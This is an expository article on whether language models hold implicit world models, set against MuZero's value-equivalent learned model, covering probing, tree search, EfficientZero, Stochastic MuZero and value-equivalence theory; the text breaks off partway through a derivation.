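# Implicit World Models in Language Models, Compared with MuZero's Learned Model

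## What a world model is and how one can be implicit

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal structure that tracks the state of an environment and how that state changes. The state is the facts about the environment at a given moment that affect what can happen next. In chess, the state consists of the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts that depend on earlier moves, such as whether a king may still castle. A program with a world model can work out where a move would lead without playing it.

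Engineers can write such a model by hand, as they do when they give a chess program the rules, or they can train a neural network to predict what its sensors will show next. Large language models and MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2019, are more recent and fit neither description. Language models are first trained only to predict the next piece of text. MuZero learns a model of its games that has to predict rewards, good moves and how well the game will go, but its training doesn't require the model to reproduce the board or the screen. It is an open question what else these networks learn to represent in the process.

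The term "world model" lacks a precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu starts from a modest sense of "model", in which a model of the atmosphere leaves out most details and keeps those needed for weather forecasting. By that standard, an incomplete world model is still a world model, and the question for a given network is which facts it kept.

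### Predicting text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Other symbols serve just as well, and researchers have trained the same kind of network on game transcripts with one token per move. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence of $N$ tokens, where $w_{<k}$ means all the tokens before the $k$-th:

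$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}P(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

Next-token prediction means adjusting the network's weights so that the tokens which actually came next get high probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(w_k\mid w_{<k}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds about 4.6. No term in this sum mentions the facts behind the text. Anything that sharpens the guesses lowers the loss, whether it is a stock of memorised phrases or a running record of which character is in which room.

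Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the vector after the last layer.

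Most of the evidence about hidden world models comes from a network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a small transformer that continues transcripts of the board game Othello. It has eight layers and uses 512 numbers for each position in the transcript. Large models have far more of both. The layers share the residual stream, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) warn in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that several layers may read and write the same information, so an edit at one layer may do little unless the researcher repeats it at others.

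### States, actions, rewards and value

MuZero comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. This setting is usually described as a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$ and the program takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include any information from the past that affects what happens next.

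A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.73. Value is a single number, so it leaves out much of the information about a state. For example, two chess positions can have the same value even if almost none of their pieces are on the same squares.

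Often the program cannot see the state, only an observation that depends on it. A card player, for example, sees only one hand and the discards. The best available summary is then the belief state, which is the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state after seeing the sequence so far. For this reason, Zhu cautions against equating a network's internal vector with the environment's state. The vector may approximate a belief state or hold other predictive information, without matching the true state one-to-one. A language model is constantly in this position. A story may say that the keys went into a drawer, and a sentence forty lines later may depend on where they are, but the text never describes the room completely.

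### Reconstructive, value-oriented and implicit models

The term's recent popularity owes a good deal to *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a reconstructive model, meaning a learned model that training pushes to reproduce observations. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, breaks their method into three stages:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress each screen image into a short vector and to rebuild the image from it.
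2. A recurrent network learns to predict a probability distribution over the next vector, given the current vector, the action and its memory of earlier steps.
3. A small controller learns to act, and it can practise inside the futures that the recurrent network generates.

Dreamer, a later family of systems, trains its parts together and also predicts rewards, but it still reconstructs observations. Reconstruction ties the internal state to the sensor data and makes the network use capacity on everything on the screen, whether or not it is relevant.

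MuZero's dynamics function takes an internal state and a hypothetical action and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward. Training checks only the rewards, values and policies predicted from these states, not reconstructed images. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) says MuZero differs from earlier algorithms because it learns a value-equivalent model. A model is value-equivalent if it gives the same value calculations as the real environment for a chosen set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model can be good for decisions even if it reconstructs pixels badly, while a visually accurate model can be poor for control because it misses structure that affects reward. For example, leaving out a bullet two pixels wide barely changes the average pixel error, but that bullet can end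 the game.

A language model has no dynamics function and receives no reward during next-token training. If it contains a world model, it learned that model while being trained to predict text. Zhu explains how this could happen when a record of an interaction is written as one token sequence: the task, an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on. The next-token loss trains the network to predict both the actor's actions, which amounts to learning a policy, and the observations that follow them, which amounts to learning dynamics. Ordinary text contains many loose records like this, such as recipes, bug reports and accounts of football matches. Zhu adds that a model can produce plausible continuations without having learned accurate dynamics, especially under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches.

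The word "implicit" can confuse readers of this literature because it has two meanings. Oh calls a world model explicit when a program can query its transition model directly to simulate an action's effects, and implicit when the predictive structure is inside representations or policies, with no separate dynamics function. By this definition, MuZero is explicit and language models are implicit. Other researchers use "implicit" for models that don't predict observations. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) treats "implicit" and "value-equivalent" as synonyms and applies both to MuZero, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists MuZero among implicit approaches.

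From here on, "implicit world model" means a model that no part of the training objective explicitly specifies and that researchers must infer from a system's activations or behaviour. MuZero's model is called "value-oriented" or "value-equivalent", never "implicit". However, MuZero's internal state might encode the location of every piece, for example, even though no part of the loss refers to pieces. This information would be implicit despite being inside an explicit model, and researchers would have to look for it with the same tools they use on language models.

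### Four senses of having a world model

People who say that a network has a world model can mean at least four things, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most:

1. Readable state: researchers can recover the state from the network's activations.
2. Used state: the network relies on that information when it produces its output.
3. Consistent behaviour: the network's outputs, taken over many inputs, fit one coherent set of states and transitions.
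4. Transfer: the network applies the same structure to tasks on which it did not train.

Researchers usually test for a readable state with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, save the activations at some layer and label each case with the true state. Then they train the probe on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. The probe has to be simple, and is often linear, because a powerful probe could work out the state itself even if the network had not.

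Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn this practice into a definition. The world $W$ produces the input through an observation function $\alpha$, the first part of the network $f_1$ maps the input to activations $Z$, and a simple function $g$ maps the activations to a simplified description $M$ of the world. The activations contain a world model if

$$\varphi_1 = g\circ f_1\circ\alpha,$$

where $\varphi_1$ is a simple or humanly interpretable function that goes from the world straight to the description. Put less formally, reading the network has to give the same answer as looking at the world. Real networks satisfy this only approximately. The definition also concerns the present state alone; its authors leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network can meet it without being able to simulate anything.

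They add two conditions to keep the definition from being trivial. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same description from the raw input. This matters because the input may already contain the hidden state. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a window of $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity generally contains a smoothly distorted copy of the full $n$-dimensional state of a dynamical system. A network that appears to have inferred the hidden state may therefore have done little more than keep its inputs. A world model counts as "emergent" only if no simple function recovers it from the output. A representation of sentiment inside a sentiment classifier fails this condition because the classifier's output already gives the sentiment.

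Even if a probe passes all these tests, the network may not use the information the probe decodes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Similarly, suppose a network's activations divide into two parts, and the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first part could recover the state perfectly, even though erasing that part would not change the output.

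To test whether a network uses the information it encodes, researchers intervene by editing its activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. This is good evidence that the network used sentiment in its predictions, though only in part, since sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

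Consistent behaviour calls for a different sort of evidence, and researchers disagree about what should count. Some judge a world model by what the system does, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg refuse to infer one even from perfect accuracy, because a lookup table indexed by move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe board and it would be odd to call the table a model of the game. The items in the list are therefore not cumulative, since the table behaves consistently but has no meaningful readable state. High accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan but did very badly once researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, though a coherent street map would have let it find detours.

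Transfer is the hardest test to pass, because the structure must be useful for something beyond the outputs that produced it. Oh gives reuse as a main attraction of explicit models, since an agent can learn how the environment responds once and then apply that knowledge to a new goal. MuZero's training doesn't ensure this, because its targets come from one reward, and the model may lack features that never affected that reward but matter for a new goal. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that, in general-purpose language models, researchers will find at most a "local" world model, which works for some kinds of input and explains nothing about the others.

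### Whether language models count

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and AMI Labs, thinks that token prediction is the wrong foundation. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) argues that a world model should take an observation and an action and predict the outcome in an abstract representation space. A generative model has to predict every detail of its data. LeCun grants that this works very well for text but holds that it fails for video and other high-dimensional, noisy signals, where most of the detail is unpredictable. He also criticizes planning in agents built on language models, which map a situation directly to an action without predicting what the action would do.

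His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network encodes the present observation, a second predicts the encoding of the next observation given the action, and training compares that prediction with the encoding of the actual next observation. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the future is easier to predict in a learned representation space than in the space of observations. The known danger is collapse, where the encoder maps every observation to the same vector. Predictions are then perfect but useless, so JEPA training needs an extra mechanism to prevent this.

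MuZero has the form that LeCun asks for, an action-conditioned predictor in an abstract space. Its reward and value targets discourage the abstract state from collapsing to a constant, because a constant state could not predict rewards that differ. But MuZero uses reinforcement learning, which LeCun advises researchers to abandon in favour of planning with a model, except when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome.

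The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) answers LeCun by treating world models as a formal class that already includes language models. Let $V$ be the vocabulary. The states are all finite token sequences, $S=V^*$, the actions are single tokens, $A=V$, and the transition appends the chosen token to the sequence. The trained network supplies the policy. Under this definition, a language model is a tightly restricted world model. Its states are discrete, it acts one token at a time, and it infers its situation again from the context on every pass. It is also trained on raw text and uses a transformer, which suits discrete tokens. Dubois argues that research can relax these restrictions one by one, and places JEPA at the far end of the same spectrum.

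The construction is sound, but any next-token predictor would satisfy it, even a lookup table, because the transition rule only appends tokens. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy. The substantive part of the case is therefore the empirical claim that tokens are only the interface and that the world state, if there is one, is in the activations. Dubois supports this claim with probing results on game-trained and general language models. The two authors disagree less about the goal than the argument suggests, since Dubois agrees that current language models cannot plan in an action-conditioned latent space.

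Another objection would apply even to a language model that planned well. Li, Hopkins and colleagues use the phrase "surface statistics" for a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process generating a sequence, and they cite Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for the philosophical argument that sequence training is inherently limiting. Bender and Koller's own claim, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is about meaning, which they define as the relation between linguistic form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form gets no signal about what lies outside language, and so cannot learn meaning.

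Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict one person's replies well enough to pass for them in small talk. Then the other person describes a newly invented coconut catapult and, later, asks for help against a bear. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it can only draw on earlier replies to similar wording. They argue that more text would not help, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world.

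Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. In remarks in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, he calls text a projection of the world and says that a network that learns to predict text acquires a compressed, abstract and usable representation of the world and of people. Bender and Koller also speak of a projection, from communicative intents into linguistic forms, but they consider it hopeless to recover the intents from the forms alone.

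A successful probe would not by itself refute Bender and Koller's argument. They accept that internal representations capture aspects of meaning such as semantic similarity, but they call this a weak reflection of actual meaning. Their argument is also narrower than its reputation, because it covers only systems trained on form alone. They concede that Java programs with unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, offer partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret the tests. Language models that undergo fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after next-token training may also fall outside the strict argument, depending on what the added training connects their words to.

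## How MuZero learns a model from rewards, values and policies

MuZero descends from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search used a perfect simulator of the game's rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal replies and detect the end of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced that simulator with a learned model. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it looks ahead to.

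### The three functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks that train together. With $\theta$ standing for all their weights, they compute

$$s^0=h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,\,s^k=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad \mathbf{p}^k,\,v^k=f_\theta(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into an internal state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ advances that state by one hypothetical action and predicts the reward. The prediction function $f$ takes any internal state and returns a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. The superscript counts imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the internal state after three imagined moves. MuZero has no observed board or screen for $s^3$, because nobody has played those moves.

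In chess, $h$ receives the last 100 board positions, which is enough history to predict draws correctly. In the Atari video games, it receives the last 32 colour frames, each 96 by 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them, since an Atari action may have no visible effect. The internal state for Atari consists of 256 grids of 6 by 6 numbers, or 9,216 numbers in total, about 1% of the number of pixel values in the input. The internal state for chess consists of 256 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, far more than are needed to record a chess position.

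The chess network's internal state is large enough to store the whole board, and the network's design makes this convenient. The state has the same grid as the board, the networks process it with local filters, and $g$ receives each move as marks on the grid, with one plane for the square a piece leaves and another for the square it goes to. Information about a square can therefore stay at that square, though training determines whether it does.

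### Tree search over internal states

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one node at a time and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best. In AlphaZero each node was a real game position; in MuZero it is an internal state. For every action $a$ from a state $s$, the tree stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a mean value $Q(s,a)$ and a prior probability $P(s,a)$, which comes from the policy that $f$ predicts. Each simulation then goes through three stages:

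1. Selection: starting from $s^0$, the search follows the highest-scoring action at each node until it reaches an action it has not tried.
2. Expansion: $g$ computes the reward and internal state that follow from this action, $f$ computes a policy and a value for the new state, and the search adds the state to the tree.
3. Backup: the search carries the new value back towards the root, adding the predicted rewards along the path and discounting as it goes, and updates $Q$ and $N$ for every action on the path.

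The score in the selection stage is

$$Q(s,a)+c_n\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)},\qquad c_n=1.25+\log\frac{n+19653}{19652},$$

where $n$ is the total number of visits to all the actions from $s$. The logarithm hardly matters in practice, since it adds only about 0.04 after 800 simulations. What remains is a trade-off between an action's average result so far and a bonus for actions that the policy favours but the search has rarely visited. Atari scores have no fixed scale, so MuZero first rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree.

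Suppose a node has two actions. Action A has a prior of 0.7, six visits and a mean value of 0.6, while action B has a prior of 0.3 and no visits. A scores $0.6+0.7\times(\sqrt6/7)\times1.25\approx0.91$ and B scores $0+0.3\times\sqrt6\times1.25\approx0.92$, so the search selects B in the seventh simulation. If that simulation returns a value of 0.2, B's score falls to about 0.70 while A's rises to about 0.93, and the search selects A again.

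MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. The share of visits that each action received at the root becomes the search policy $\pi_t$, from which MuZero draws its move. The search also returns a value estimate $\nu_t$ for the current situation. Both usually improve on what $f$ predicted before the search, because the search takes into account what follows each action. MuZero uses this improvement to train the network.

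Beyond the root, the search has no access to the rules, so it may include illegal moves or continue past checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues could leave out checks for illegal moves and finished games because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games, and learns to keep predicting the same value once a game has ended.

### Training on five unrolled steps

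The training data are games that MuZero played against itself, or its own Atari sessions. For each example, training picks a moment $t$ in a stored game and computes $s^0$ from the observations up to that moment. It then applies $g$ five times, feeding in the five actions that MuZero actually took next. The model sees none of the five later observations. At each step, training compares the predicted reward, value and policy with targets from the stored game:

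$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(E^k_{\text{reward}}+E^k_{\text{value}}+E^k_{\text{policy}}\big)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,\qquad K=5.$$

The three errors at step $k$ measure how far the predicted reward $r_t^k$ is from the observed reward $u_{t+k}$, the predicted value $v_t^k$ from a value target $z_{t+k}$, and the predicted policy $\mathbf{p}_t^k$ from the search policy $\pi_{t+k}$ at the time of play. The last term discourages large weights. The value target $z$ adds up the next $n$ observed rewards and then substitutes the search's own estimate for everything after them:

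$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}.$$

If the discount is 0.9, the three observed rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the search value three steps later is 2, then the value target is $0+0.9\times1+0.81\times0+0.729\times2=2.358$.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this use of a later estimate bootstrapping. In Atari, MuZero uses ten observed rewards and a discount of 0.997, so the search estimate enters the target with a weight of about 0.97. When rewards are small or rare, the target is mostly MuZero's own estimate of the position ten steps later. In the board games, the target is the final result, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. Those games have no rewards along the way, so MuZero omits the reward term and learns its model only from values and policies.

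Training backpropagates the errors from all the steps through $g$ and into $h$. If a detail of a position matters only for a move four turns later, the error at that step still trains $h$ to record the detail.

MuZero's original loss does not compare internal states with a board, a screen or any other description of the game, or with each other. After one move, MuZero can compute an internal state either by applying $g$ to the old state or by applying $h$ to the new position. Both results represent the same position, but they can be completely different vectors as long as $f$ and $g$ produce good predictions from each. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

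This freedom has limits because the training targets depend on the game. In chess, the search policy never puts weight on an illegal move at the root. A model that doesn't represent the pin on a knight will sometimes give probability to an illegal move by that knight, which raises its policy loss. The loss thus rewards keeping some facts about the board, even though none of them is an explicit target. Later experiments examine how much the trained model actually keeps.

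### Results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where it also used a smaller network for each position in the search. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2041% and its mean was 4999%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The previous record-holder, R2D2, which learned without a model, had a median of 1921% and a mean of 4025%. MuZero scored more than a hundred times the human level in a few games, which raised its mean.

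MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must carry out a long series of correct actions before the first reward. Until MuZero receives a reward, its reward and value targets are all zero, and an internal state that never changes would fit them perfectly. A model trained to reconstruct its observations could still learn what the rooms look like.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the amount of search. In Go, MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but its play kept improving with up to 10 seconds, and it matched an AlphaZero that searched with a perfect simulator. In Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go. The trained policy played Atari well even with a single simulation, which means no lookahead. High Atari scores are therefore weak evidence that MuZero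 learned a good model of the game, since much of the skill was in the policy by the end of training.

The search still mattered during training. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers replaced MuZero's objective with a standard model-free one and kept the network size and amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suspect that search results make better training targets than the noisier targets used in the model-free method.

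### Learning from less data

The Atari record took 20 billion frames of play per game. The 2019 paper also included MuZero Reanalyze, a version that needs fewer frames. It reruns the search on positions from earlier play, using the latest network, to get more up-to-date training targets. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median human-normalized score of 731%.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, used much less data, about two hours of play per game. They argue that MuZero's targets provide too little training signal for the dynamics function when data are scarce. A reward is a single number and is often zero, and the value targets are noisy because they depend on earlier estimates. Their program, EfficientZero, adds a consistency loss, which trains the internal state that $g$ predicts for a later step to match the state that $h$ computes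 from the actual observation at that step. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at each step. Small networks transform the two states before the comparison, and training treats the encoded observation as a fixed target, so the loss adjusts only the prediction.

EfficientZero makes two other changes. It predicts the sum of rewards over several steps instead of the exact step at which each reward arrives, because predicting that a Pong player will miss the ball is much easier than predicting the frame in which the point will be lost. It also corrects value targets from old games by running a new search with the current policy. The scores below are percentages of the human score on 26 Atari games. The MuZero baseline is Ye and colleagues' own implementation.

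| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56.2 | 22.7 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 88.1 | 34.0 |
| EfficientZero without the summed-reward prediction | 148.2 | 55.2 |
| EfficientZero | 194.3 | 109.0 |

Removing the consistency loss hurt performance the most. To find out why, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and trained a decoder to reconstruct the screen from internal states. The decoder could reconstruct the current screen from the output of $h$ whether or not the network had been trained with the consistency loss. It could recover the basic picture from states predicted by $g$ only if the network had been trained with that loss.

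The other network's predicted states may still have contained a picture of the screen. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift between the states that $h$ produces and those that $g$ produces, and a decoder may fail on information that is present in an unfamiliar form. Still, the original loss permits this shift. The output of $h$ also held enough information to redraw the screen, even though nothing in training required it.

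The consistency loss makes MuZero more like LeCun's JEPA, which also learns by predicting encodings. It still differs from reconstruction, since $h$ can leave out details of the screen. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) write in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that several of MuZero's successors, including programs that control simulated robots, add such a loss to stabilise training. They add that the loss lets the model learn useful transitions before its value estimates are accurate.

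### Modelling chance

The 2019 model is deterministic, so the same internal state and action always lead to the same next state. DeepMind researchers first extended MuZero to arbitrary action spaces and to learning from fixed records of past play, then turned to environments that involve chance.

A deterministic model can overvalue an action whose outcome is random. Suppose that opening a box reveals a prize or a trap with equal probability. Taking the prize is worth 1, taking the trap is worth −1 and leaving either alone is worth 0. A program that plays well takes only prizes, so in its records "open, take" always ends with a reward of 1. A model that predicts value from the action sequence alone will learn that "open, take" is worth 1. The search then assigns opening the box a value close to 1, although its true value is 0.5, and chooses it over a certain reward of 0.6.

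*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* analyses this error. In that paper (2020), the remedy is to condition the second choice on what the environment revealed, written $w$, and to average over the possibilities:

$$\sum_{w}p(w)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\psi(\cdot\mid w)}\big[\hat V(w,a)\big],$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of each revelation after the first action, $\psi$ is the policy under evaluation and $\hat V$ is the predicted value. For the box, this gives $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$, the correct value. MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well on the paper's stochastic tests. Its value prediction after the first action alone is correct, and the learned policy steers the search away from a misleading branch unless that branch begins with the most probable action.

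*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, whose model accounts for chance by splitting each transition in two. The program's action leads deterministically to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between nodes where the program picks an action and nodes where the search draws an outcome from the predicted probabilities.

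The model learns the possible chance outcomes without being given a list of them. During training, an encoder assigns the next observation one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict each code's probability from the afterstate. Schrittwieser reports in a post on the method (2022) that the model settled on a single outcome in Go, where nothing is random, and used 21 in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice. This is good evidence that a model can discover the structure of a game without a description of it, although here the training signal included later observations as well as rewards, values and policies.

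Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as the original MuZero, and in backgammon it beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong conventional program, with a far smaller search. It also did much better than MuZero in the sliding-tile game 2048, averaging about 510,000 points. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) calls this score comparable to those of other learning programs, while Schrittwieser's post describes it as better than those of the best earlier ones, which had a simulator of the game. Ozair, Li and colleagues had already used discrete codes of this kind in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021). In chess, with the opponent treated as part of an unpredictable environment, their method outperformed a version of MuZero that learned from fixed records. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes newer variants that combine the chance nodes with a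 more efficient form of search.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theory of why planning can work in a model that gets much of the environment wrong. The theory rests on the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,S'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,A)}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\big].$$

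The operator takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state and returns an updated function. A state's new number is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted old number of the next state. Applying the operator repeatedly to any starting function leads to the true value function $v_\pi$. Someone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can compute these updates exactly for all states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning has to estimate them from sampled transitions or, in the case of MuZero's relatives, from a learned model.

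A model $\tilde m=(\tilde r,\tilde p)$ consists of approximate rewards and transition probabilities, and it has Bellman operators $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ of its own. Grimm and colleagues call it value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

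For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states, which $v$ rates at 4 and 6. With a discount of 0.9, the update gives $1+0.9\times5=5.5$. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, rated 5, also gives 5.5. This model is wrong about where the action leads, but no calculation with this $v$ can reveal the mistake.

Adding functions to the set exposes such errors. Suppose a second function assigns 16, 36 and 25 to the same three states. For this function, the environment's average is 26 and the model's is 25, so the model is no longer in the class. Each new policy or function can only remove models from the class, and the true model always remains.

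If the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model is equivalent. The function that is zero everywhere makes the update equal to the expected reward, so an equivalent model must have the right rewards. A function that is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere adds $\gamma$ times the probability of moving to that state. If the policy always takes a particular action, an equivalent model must therefore match the probability that this action leads to that state. Repeating this for each state and action determines every transition probability.

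Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the class of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, when the numbers of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and actions $|\mathcal{A}|$ are finite and the rewards are known. With $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the class of transition models has dimension at most $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk)$. For example, a transition model with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free numbers. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200 of them free, and four policies and ten functions leave none.

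The practical argument for value equivalence is that models have limited capacity. A model fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual way to predict the next state, spreads its errors over everything it predicts. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially when the models were tightly constrained.

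The paper conjectures that MuZero fits this scheme, though the mapping ignores many details. MuZero's loss applies the operator along sequences of actions from its own policies, and the functions include its values and the components of its policy. Among the earlier algorithms compared, only MuZero uses both many policies and many functions, which the paper suggests may explain its stronger results.

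### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition has an awkward consequence: the more functions a model has to satisfy, the closer it comes to describing everything, including what the program has no use for. Most functions of the state are not the value function of any policy, so a planner may never need them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, keep only the ones that are. They apply the Bellman operator $k$ times instead of once and let $k$ grow without limit. Every starting function then turns into a value function, and the requirement reduces to

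$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi)=\{\tilde m:\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\ \text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\}.$$

A model belongs to this class if every policy in $\Pi$ has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state.

In general the class still contains more than one model, even when $\Pi$ contains all policies. The earlier argument identified each transition using a function equal to 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, and normally no policy has that as its value function. For example, a corridor junction might lead at random to one of two rooms that are identical except that one has blue wallpaper and the other green. Any policy that ignores the wallpaper does equally well in both rooms, so a model that always leads to the blue room gives that policy the right value. Only a function that assigns the two rooms different values could reveal the error.

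Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in question depends only on $x$. Then the proper class is strictly larger than the class for one-step updates with all functions, and a model may give $y$ any behaviour without affecting the plan. In a video game, $y$ might be the clouds drifting in the background.

Despite this looseness, an optimal policy in any model of $\mathcal{M}^\infty(\mathbb{\Pi})$, where $\mathbb{\Pi}$ is the set of all policies, is also optimal in the environment. Every policy has the same value in both, so the ranking of policies is also the same. Matching only the deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state, is enough, since at least one of them is always optimal. Leaving out a single deterministic policy can break the guarantee, because it might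 be the only optimal one.

A model of this kind can get transitions badly wrong and still be as useful to a planner as the true rules. In a small grid world of four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues drew a model from the proper class and traced the best policy's paths through it. Many steps ran diagonally, which the real environment does not allow, but the errors balanced out, so all policies kept their correct values.

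### How far MuZero's loss enforces it

Grimm and colleagues connect the proper class to MuZero through a simplified loss. They leave out the policy term, use squared errors in place of the Atari version's cross-entropy, and treat the search's value estimates as equal to the network's own:

$$\ell^\mu_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}(z_{t+k}-v_t^k)^2+(u_{t+k}-r_t^k)^2.$$

They then show that, for the policy $\pi$ that generated the data,

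$$\big\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi\big\rVert_{d_\pi}^2\le C\cdot\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ell^\mu_t],$$

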